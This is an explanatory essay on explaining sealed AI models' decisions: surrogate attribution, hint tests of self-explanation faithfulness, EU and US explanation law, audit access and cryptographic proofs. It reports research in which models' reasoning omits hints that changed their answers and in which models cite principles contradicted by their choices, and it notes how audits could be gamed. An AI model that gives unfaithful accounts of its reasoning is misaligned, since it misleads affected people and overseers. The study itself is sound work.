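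Support is a useful screen because the explainer can calculate it without querying the sealed model. Confidence does not work as a substitute. On the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident, the typical match was 57%, slightly below the 61% on the rest. A model can have high confidence in an answer without relying on any one sentence.

The method works mainly for "true" answers, which made up more than four-fifths of the high-support prompts. For "false" answers, even high support raised the match to only 53–68%. A passage often states a true fact in one sentence, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, in which case there is no sentence to delete. The same difficulty would arise if a loan were refused because the application never mentioned a guarantor.

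The hosted model's errors are even harder to explain. When it was wrong, the two models shared the top sentence on 66–80% of high-support prompts if Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but on only 40–49% if Qwen was right, no better than on low-support prompts. An applicant who believes the lender's model misread her application may therefore get little help from a surrogate that read it correctly.

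### Finding the source of an agent's action

A study of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, seems to suggest the opposite. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) found that a surrogate can trace an agent's action to its source without behaving like the agent. The paper's benchmark contains 1,396 questions about actions such as cancelling a flight or updating an address. An auditor might ask which policy governed the action, or where the agent got a particular value. The task is to find the source in the record of messages, policies and tool results that preceded the action.

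Their method gives this record to small open models of two to three billion parameters. It presents the agent's action beside an alternative based on the auditor's question, then uses gradients to measure how much each part of the record affects the choice between them. It also gives more weight to text that resembles the question. Three small models, with a slightly larger one to settle disagreements, found the right source for 64.5% of GPT-4.1's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models that read the whole record directly, found it for 60.4%.

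In a separate test, the agent was an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the researchers could also use it as its own surrogate. Two Granite surrogates reproduced the agent's actions much less often than Qwen did, but ranked the right sources higher. Across the surrogates tested, closer agreement on actions did not consistently lead to better attributions.

This doesn't contradict the BoolQ results, because the two tests define "right" differently. Chlenski and colleagues compare the surrogate with the target's own response to a deletion. The agent benchmark compares the surrogate with a source that people have checked in the visible record, which its creators distinguish from what caused the action inside the agent. A different model can identify the policy that justifies a cancellation, just as a human auditor can, whether or not the policy influenced the agent.

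One of the surrogates' errors on the benchmark shows the difference. An agent found a customer's ZIP code in an old order, used it to redirect a pending delivery, and then entered it in her account. When asked where the ZIP code in the account came from, the surrogates chose the delivery update. The benchmark counts this as wrong because the code first appeared in the old order. But the agent may well have copied it from the delivery update, and deleting the old order alone might have changed nothing. For an auditor tracing the customer's data, the old order is still the better answer. The method answered 36.5% of such questions correctly, compared with Claude's 67.7%, and mostly chose a later mention of the value over its origin.

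### Testing a surrogate before relying on it

The right test therefore depends on the claim. If the surrogate suggests that a policy in the record authorised an action, an auditor can check this by reading the policy. But a claim that a particular sentence changed a sealed model's answer needs evidence from that model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, propose a cheap way to collect such evidence. They produce LIME or SHAP explanations from both the surrogate and the target on up to 50 inputs for which the two models give the same answer. They accept the surrogate only if its explanations achieve at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own, at a 99% confidence level. They then use it for each new input on which the answers agree, and query the target extensively for the others. This cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to 88%. The BoolQ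 errors support checking for matching answers, but also show that this check isn't enough by itself.

"Fidelity" has another meaning here, which is how accurately the explanation predicts the target's outputs for altered inputs. If most alterations leave the answer unchanged, explanations that rank the sentences very differently can all score well. An explainer who wants to name the most influential sentence should test that directly, by deleting the same sentences from a sample of real applications and comparing how the surrogate's and the target's answers change. The surrogate should identify the target's most influential sentence clearly better than random choice or word overlap does, and the explainer should score refusals and approvals separately. The explainer can also use the sample to decide how much support a surrogate's answer needs before its top sentence is worth reporting.

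For an individual decision, the surrogate is most useful for choosing what to test on the sealed model. If the sealed model returns log-probabilities, testing all of a ten-sentence application takes so few calls that a surrogate saves little. If it returns only text, checking just the sentence that the surrogate picked takes about 200 calls instead of 1,100, but if deleting that sentence has little effect, the explainer has to test the others. A surrogate saves more calls on longer documents. In *AttriBoT*, the ten sentences that the eight-billion-parameter Llama ranked highest included 85% of those with exceptional influence on the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model could then score only those ten.

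A surrogate may match a closed model's response to one kind of change but not to another. When Chlenski and colleagues rewrote the instructions instead of deleting evidence, the average r² between the resulting shifts in two models' log-odds was only 0.092. A lender that wants to know how its instructions affect decisions must therefore vary the instructions in its test, and it must repeat the test over time. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, because the hosted model had changed.

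## Can a sealed model explain itself?

Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. For most users of a hosted model, the model's own account is the only explanation available, because they have neither the access nor the budget for deletion experiments. These self-explanations help readers predict what a model will do, but they omit real influences and cite irrelevant ones often enough that a single self-explanation can't establish why the model made a particular decision.

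### Justifications, reasoning text and summaries

If a lender's model refuses an application and someone then asks why, the model generates a justification from the conversation so far. This new text isn't guaranteed to match the computation behind the refusal. Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, comes before the answer and can help cause it, but it may leave out something that influenced both the reasoning and the answer. A provider that keeps the reasoning text private may offer a summary instead.

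Most of the leading providers show only a summary of the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, and newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, omit even the summary unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also hides the reasoning text of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplies a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. DeepSeek's API returns the reasoning text in a separate field, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks other firms that host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the reasoning text by default.

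Summarizing a model's reasoning adds another step at which a factor that influenced the decision can be left out. A different model writes Claude's summaries. Anthropic states that they preserve the key ideas, but outsiders cannot check this against the original reasoning. Users also cannot rely on asking Claude to include its reasoning in the answer, because several recent Claude models may refuse.

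### Planting a hint

A tester without access to a model's weights doesn't know what caused an answer, but she can introduce a possible cause herself. She asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the answer switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

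Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to reasoning text, using six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length does not indicate honesty. In a further experiment, training made a model use hints more often to earn rewards, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

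Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, some from early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, and in 10,276 runs a written hint moved the answer to the wrong option. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, as two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

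Young also classified the same cases with keyword rules, using a panel of three other judge models for cases that matched no keyword. This second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and the two methods' results differed sharply for some hints.

| Hint | Cases | Claude judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
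| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the keyword rules accepted any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then gives a separate argument for the same option can pass the keyword rules but fail the judge's test. An applicant would want the judge's standard, because an explanation can mention a factor and still mislead her about how much it mattered.

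The rise in acknowledgement rates from 25% in 2025 to about 70% in 2026 doesn't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible changes to the hosted model between the tests.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so some answers may have omitted the hint just because they were short. The percentages don't apply to provider summaries, so a deployer who relies on those would need to run the hint test on them.

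### Mentioning what matters, and only that

A model could get a perfect score on the hint test by mentioning everything in its input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that also penalises mentions of factors that made no difference. In the paper's example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and infers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the tester inserts the word "secretly", the model infers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Its explanation should therefore mention "secretly", but would be penalised for doing so if the answer had stayed the same.

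Suppose a lender submits 100 applications twice, the second time with the added sentence "My cousin works at your branch", and asks the model to justify each second decision. The results might look like this:

| | Justification mentions the cousin | Justification does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Decision unchanged | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

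The hint test looks only at the first row and gives the model 15/20, or 75%. But of the 40 justifications that mention the cousin, only 15 concern a decision that the sentence changed. A reader who sees the cousin mentioned would be wrong more often than right to conclude that it changed the outcome. The stricter test measures the correlation between influence and mention across all four cells:

φ = (15 × 55 − 25 × 5) / √(20 × 80 × 40 × 60) = 700 / 1,960 ≈ 0.36

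A value of 1 would mean that the justifications mentioned the cousin in exactly the cases where the sentence changed the decision. If all 100 justifications mentioned the cousin, the hint test would give 100%, but the mentions would not show which decisions the sentence had changed. Cheah and colleagues count that as a correlation of zero.

The test counts a sentence as influential only if it changes the decision. If a sentence lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.6, the decision stays the same, so a justification that mentions the sentence counts as an error. Comparing log-probabilities, where the API returns them, avoids this problem.

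### Changing the factor that the model cites

The tester can also start from the explanation. If the model's explanation for a refusal is debt, she lowers the debt and submits the application again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied such self-consistency checks to models' counterfactuals, lists of important words and redacted texts. Faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

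Newer models can still fail such a check badly. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle it had cited can't explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

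Results are not always this clear. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that a model may still assign a sentiment to a text after all its emotional words are removed. They treat an unchanged answer as evidence against the explanation. But as with leave-one-out, removing one reason may change nothing if another was sufficient by itself. A single resubmission isn't enough to judge the explanation, so the tester should submit each version several times and also try changing several factors together.

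### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will lose their value as better models stop following hints. That had not yet happened with the open-weight models Young tested, whose average rates of switching to the hinted option ranged from 20% to 45%. Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's decisions on similar cases, as it should if it reveals how the model decides. This test is useful either way, because it is closer to what an applicant needs.

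In their test, a second model plays the reader. It sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the first model's answer to the new question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

where NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If a reader predicts 80 of 100 lending decisions correctly without explanations and 86 with them, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. The explanations have removed 30% of the errors. A negative score means that they made the predictions worse.

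The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from real tabular data on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the two cases in each of these pairs differed in at most two features. Five models served as readers. Explanations helped for every model tested, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. They helped most with diabetes classification, with an average score of 42.8%, and least with moral dilemmas, with an average of 6%.

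These averages include explanations that made matters worse. For GPT-5.2, 7.7% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. The figure was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 15% for the smallest open model. Some of these failures occur because models answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimate that perfect knowledge of each model's usual answer would give a score of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, while their explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's.

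An explanation might help readers predict a model's behavior just because it is sensible, not because the model knows anything special about itself. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, they scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the replacements. The researchers see this as evidence of self-knowledge, and the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write reasoning text first. But the replacements still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

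### Training a model to report its own reasons

Providers may be able to increase this self-knowledge, or at least get models to disclose more of it. Cheah and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an inserted phrase that had changed the decision, or left out one that had not. Whether a phrase changed the decision depended on the model's own behaviour, so the researchers had to recompute this as training went on. The correlation between influence and mention, the φ of the cousin example, rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. It reached 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training.

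They also used ordinary supervised training to teach a model to answer yes or no when asked whether a phrase had changed its decision. Its predictions improved greatly, to a correlation above 0.66, but its free-form explanations still didn't mention the phrases it could identify. A lender's model might therefore answer correctly when asked whether the cousin mattered, but leave the cousin out when asked to explain its decision.

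Training a model to disclose one type of influence does not reliably help it disclose others. After training on neutral words inserted at random, Llama became somewhat better at disclosing phrases that conveyed a user's bias, but training on those phrases did not help it disclose neutral words. Qwen showed no such transfer. A model trained to disclose one kind of insertion may therefore fail to disclose the influence of an applicant's postcode, which was part of the original application.

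*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) studied influences closer to those in a lending decision. Models trained to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices could then report those weights accurately. Further training on such reports made the reports more accurate, including for decisions whose weights the models had not learned through this training. Both studies suggest that models can be trained, to a degree, to report accurately on themselves, but a deployer would still need test results for the sealed model it uses.

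### From plausible to actionable

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. They attribute the plausibility partly to training for coherent, helpful replies and partly to models' tendency to agree with their users. They also cite studies in which people often found explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction was wrong. They doubt faithfulness mainly because, they argue, a model generates its explanation without access to the process behind its answer. They add that merely asking for an explanation can change the answer. If the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found is real, the claim that models lack this access is too strong.

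The paper proposes that researchers also judge explanations by actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. It suggests experiments that compare people's accuracy, confidence and harmful overrides with and without explanations, but reports none. The proposal keeps faithfulness as a criterion. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

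Elsewhere, though, they recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of a model's reasoning. This points to the best defence of explanations that may be unfaithful, which is that they can still give people reasons to check and contest. If a model lists the evidence for and against a diagnosis and a doctor makes the decision, she can compare each point with the patient's records, so how the model produced the list matters little to her. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish asking how an algorithm decided from asking why its recommendation makes sense. A nurse who receives a recommended change of dosage may need the clinical reasons for it more than a score of +0.15 for kidney function.

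The defence also has some force when the model makes the decision. Suppose a refusal letter says that the applicant has held her job for only one month, when she has held it for nine years. She can prove the statement false and demand a new decision, whether or not that statement was the real reason for the refusal. But this helps her only if the lender has to stand by its stated reasons. Otherwise, the lender can replace each reason she disproves with another and keep refusing the loan.

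For recourse, the explanation has to be faithful, because advice to stay longer in a job is useless if the model ignores job tenure. Discrimination is even harder to detect from stated reasons, as the car dilemma shows. Someone could debate the principle of not taking active measures, and even accept it, without discovering that the model's choice changed with the sex of the people at risk. The researchers found this only by swapping the men and the women and asking again.

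## Who is entitled to see more of a secret model, and on what terms?

The methods so far assume the model stays secret. But the law sometimes lets an applicant, a court or an auditor make the owner disclose more. How much more is reasonable depends partly on why the owner keeps the model secret.

### Why owners keep models secret

One reason for secrecy is commercial. EU law treats information as a trade secret if few people have it, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring model can easily meet this test. But an explanation of one decision reveals little of a complex model, and secrecy does little to protect a simple one. A competitor who guessed that the lender's score was a weighted sum of income and debt could recover both weights by comparing the scores of three applications.

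Security is another reason to limit access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, acknowledge that a leak could expose a developer's trade secrets and allow others to misuse the model. The risk of misuse is serious for a powerful general-purpose model, because whoever stole the weights could run it without the provider's safeguards. It is much smaller for a model that can only score loan applications.

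Training data may contain other people's financial or medical records, which is a strong reason not to publish it. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold the model's weights, which usually reveal far less about any one person, although models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

Owners also fear that applicants will game the rule. The fear is reasonable for features that people can change without changing the underlying risk. If a lender publishes its formula, an applicant can become a safer borrower by paying off her debts, but she can also just move them into her husband's name for a week. The lender can sometimes prevent this by checking more carefully, for example by looking at household debt over a year. Where it can't, secrecy has some value, but it also deprives honest applicants of the advice they need to get a different decision.

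These are good reasons to limit who sees a model and what they may do with the information, but not to keep the model secret from everyone. The court decided the leading European case on this distinction.

### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in case C-203/22, concerns an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had rated her credit as too poor.

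CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to this information when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

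In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough and that the company had infringed the GDPR. The decision became final, but CK still got no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her request. It said the company had met its obligation, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The court had good reason to want such a check, because the score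 the company had shown CK indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment was that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

### What the Court decided

The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so the company can't meet its duty just by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The ruling counts against the company's near silence, and also against the expert's list, because most people could not learn from a formula why they were refused.

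The Court suggested a counterfactual explanation instead. It wrote that the Vienna court could find it enough for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2017, but the Court did not make counterfactuals compulsory.

The most demanding words in the judgment may be "actually applied", which in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet did produce two different results for CK, the company must explain the difference. A counterfactual alone would not expose such a discrepancy, because a company could calculate the counterfactual with one model and make its decisions with another.

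Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule, because the right balance depends on the case.

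Consumers still can't demand the scoring logic directly, according to Recent Developments in European Consumer Law's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment. The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) notes that companies face uncertainty too, because the judgment leaves open how much the authority will see and how it will protect the information. The GDPR already binds the authorities' staff to professional secrecy, so a shortage of expertise may be the greater obstacle. The Vienna court needed an outside expert even to decide what information to request.

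### Article 86 and American credit law

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. The affected person can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

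It is less clear when this right takes effect. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) told consumers it would apply from 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act began to apply. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review names credit assessment among the affected uses.

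Article 86 was not postponed, so on its wording it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed, and a lender could argue that no credit model legally has that status yet. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin will generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For now, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

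American law requires reasons for a refusal rather than an account of the logic. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a creditor that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the creditor used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, which avoids the European dispute over what counts as automated. But the official commentary on Regulation B allows the creditor to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender in the earlier example could write "level of debt" without mentioning that halving the debt would have led to approval.

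### Explaining a model that someone else owns

These duties can fall on a company that has no access to the model's internals. CK avoided this problem by seeking her explanation from the company that produced the score. An earlier CJEU judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), supports that approach. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

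Article 86, by contrast, puts the duty on the deployer. Suppose a bank rents its credit model from a vendor and refuses anyone who scores below 20. The bank can explain the system's role by telling an applicant that she scored 10 and that its staff followed the result. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain, because the reasons for the score are inside the vendor's model. If the contract allows, the bank can submit altered applications and report which changes would have raised the score to 20. But this may not reveal whether the vendor also used data the bank never supplied, such as a neighbourhood rating looked up from her address.

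The bank's best protection is its contract with the vendor. CMS advises companies that buy automated decisions to reconsider what protections they ask vendors for. A bank would need permission to run its own tests, a list of the data the model uses, and a promise that the vendor will answer a court's questions about past decisions. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get these terms.

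### How much does an auditor need to see?

An auditor may need more access than an applicant because she examines the whole system. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone (black-box access) are not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to test. If a credit model mishandles one application in a thousand, an auditor who tries 100 random applications has about a 90% chance of missing the fault (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). With access to the model's internals, she can use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the fault.

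A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' political views. Queries can reveal cases of pandering but can't rule it out. If no classifier could tell conservative users from liberal ones by the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. Methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect, according to the paper. The paper also recommends giving auditors "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

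Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs, at minimum, to be able to query the finished model. Training data and code can suggest problems, but the same data or training procedure can produce models that behave differently. Queries test the model that people will face. They also expose less of the owner's property, and an auditor can use the same test on models with different designs.

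New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows why this minimum matters. It requires a yearly bias audit, normally based on records of past use. If too few records include candidates' race or sex, the rules don't allow the auditor to infer the missing details, so she may have to use test applications instead. To do that, she must be able to query the tool.

The two papers disagree less than the title of the first suggests, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always enough. For example, auditors cannot learn developers' intentions from queries, and those intentions often matter in American law. Cen and Alur propose deciding what the audit must prove and who bears the burden of proof before working out what access it requires.

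Suppose an auditor submits 500 applications to a lender twice, changing only the applicant's sex. The decision differs in ten pairs, and in nine of them the woman does worse. If such differences were equally likely to favour either sex, a result at least this unfavourable to women would occur about 1% of the time (11/1,024). The auditor has good evidence of discrimination without seeing the model's weights. But if the lender had to prove that its model never discriminates, even identical decisions in all 500 pairs would not be enough, and there would be a strong case for examining the model's internals.

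Auditors can study a model's internals without taking a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an API that would let them do this while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors visit facilities. They would be bound by confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. The API would need careful design, because some combinations of internal values could allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights.

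As of early 2024, the voluntary audits of leading proprietary models known to Casper and colleagues had involved only queries and limited documentation. The EU has since given regulators power to demand more. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could enforce the rules for their providers from August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Omnibus also allows the office to appoint independent auditors and to order companies to explain certain AI systems and provide access to them.

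These additional powers mainly cover systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms. A bank that builds its own credit model, or bases one on another company's language model, generally answers to national authorities instead. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in 2026 that several countries had not yet appointed theirs.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

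An audit requires the applicant to trust the auditor. Cryptography can assure her more directly that an explanation came from the same model as the decision, an assurance CK lacked. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for LIME, the method that fits a simple model to a complex one's outputs for altered copies of an input.

The system uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. The bank publishes a short string calculated from its weights, which reveals nothing about them but prevents the bank from later passing off different weights as the original ones. A zero-knowledge proof allows the bank to show that it carried out a calculation on secret data correctly, without revealing the data. The process has six steps:

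1. The bank commits to its weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and the bank either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them too.
2. The applicant sends her application along with a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two numbers and uses the sum to generate the altered copies. Neither side controls the sum, so the bank can't pick copies that produce a harmless-looking explanation.
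4. The bank runs its model on the application and the copies, then fits LIME's simple model to the results.
5. It sends the applicant the decision, the explanation, and a proof that it followed the procedure with the committed weights.
6. Her software checks the proof against the commitment.

Fitting the simple model is awkward to prove, because LIME searches for the coefficients w that minimise

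L(w) = Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁.

Here f(zᵢ) is the secret model's output for copy zᵢ, and πᵢ gives more weight to copies close to the original. The last term is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours explanations with few features. Repeating the search inside the proof would be slow, so the bank proves only that its answer is close to the best one. It uses a related "dual" problem, whose values never exceed the smallest possible loss. If the bank's coefficients give a loss of 5.02 and it finds a dual value of 5.00, its loss is at most 0.02 above the minimum.

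Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets about income and credit. A server with 64 processors took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof for small neural networks, using 300 altered copies per explanation. Checking the proof took at most about 0.12 seconds. The proof system required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

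LIME may have little to explain when a refusal is clear-cut, because the model refuses all the nearby copies too. A variant called BorderLIME first searches in several directions for a nearby application that the model would approve, then explains the model's behaviour around that point. This makes the proof more expensive:

| Average cost per explanation | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
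| Checking the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The approved application that BorderLIME finds is a counterfactual, the form of explanation the CJEU suggested, but the applicant may have no realistic way to match it.

A bank could accept this overhead for a loan decision. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, or several hundred weights, and each proof had to cover hundreds of runs of the model, so the results don't show that the system would be practical for a language model with billions of weights.

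A valid proof shows that the bank followed the agreed procedure with the committed weights. It does not show that LIME is a good explanation method, or that its simple model closely matches the secret one for applications similar to this one. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a separate proof about the training.

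The commitment must also be the same for everyone. A proof would have helped CK only if she and the phone operator had both checked their results against the same public commitment. Otherwise, Dun & Bradstreet could have given each of them a valid proof for a different model. Because a commitment fixes one set of weights, the owner has to publish a new commitment each time it updates the model.

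## How can an outsider tell that a model has changed?

Without a published commitment to the weights, an outsider usually has only the model's name, which can stay the same while the system behind it changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour without public disclosure. This definition covers an undisclosed change to a safety filter, even if the weights stay the same, but not a new model that the provider announces.

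### What can change behind a name

A hosted language model is one part of a larger system, and the provider can change any part of it.

| Component | What could change | Possible effect on a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Short job tenure counts for more |
| Numerical precision | The host rounds the weights to save memory | A borderline score falls below the threshold |
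| System prompt | The provider edits its hidden instructions | The model becomes more cautious about missing documents |
| Safety classifier | A filter on inputs and outputs becomes stricter | The filter blocks an application that mentions gambling debts |
| Retrieval | The system looks up different documents | The model reads a newer lending policy |
| Routing | The service sends some requests to another model | A smaller model handles applications at busy times |

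Rounding a model's weights, known as quantization, reduces the computing resources it needs but can change its decisions. Suppose a lender multiplies income by 1.04, subtracts twice the debt, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10.5 scores 41.6 − 21 = 20.6, so the lender approves her. If rounding reduces 1.04 to 1.0, she scores 19 and the lender refuses her.

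In Abraham and Bucknall's scheme, the model layer covers changes to the weights and their precision, and the system layer covers changes to the other components in the table. A surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and mid-conversation switches between models. Seven providers in their study run both a chatbot and an API, and none discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. If a lender's staff test a question in the chatbot, the answer may therefore come from a different system than the one that handles loan applications.

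Some changes have been obvious to users. As Ristea and Mavroudis recount in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), a training update in April 2025 made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in the same year in which users of X encountered a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

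### Snapshots and aliases

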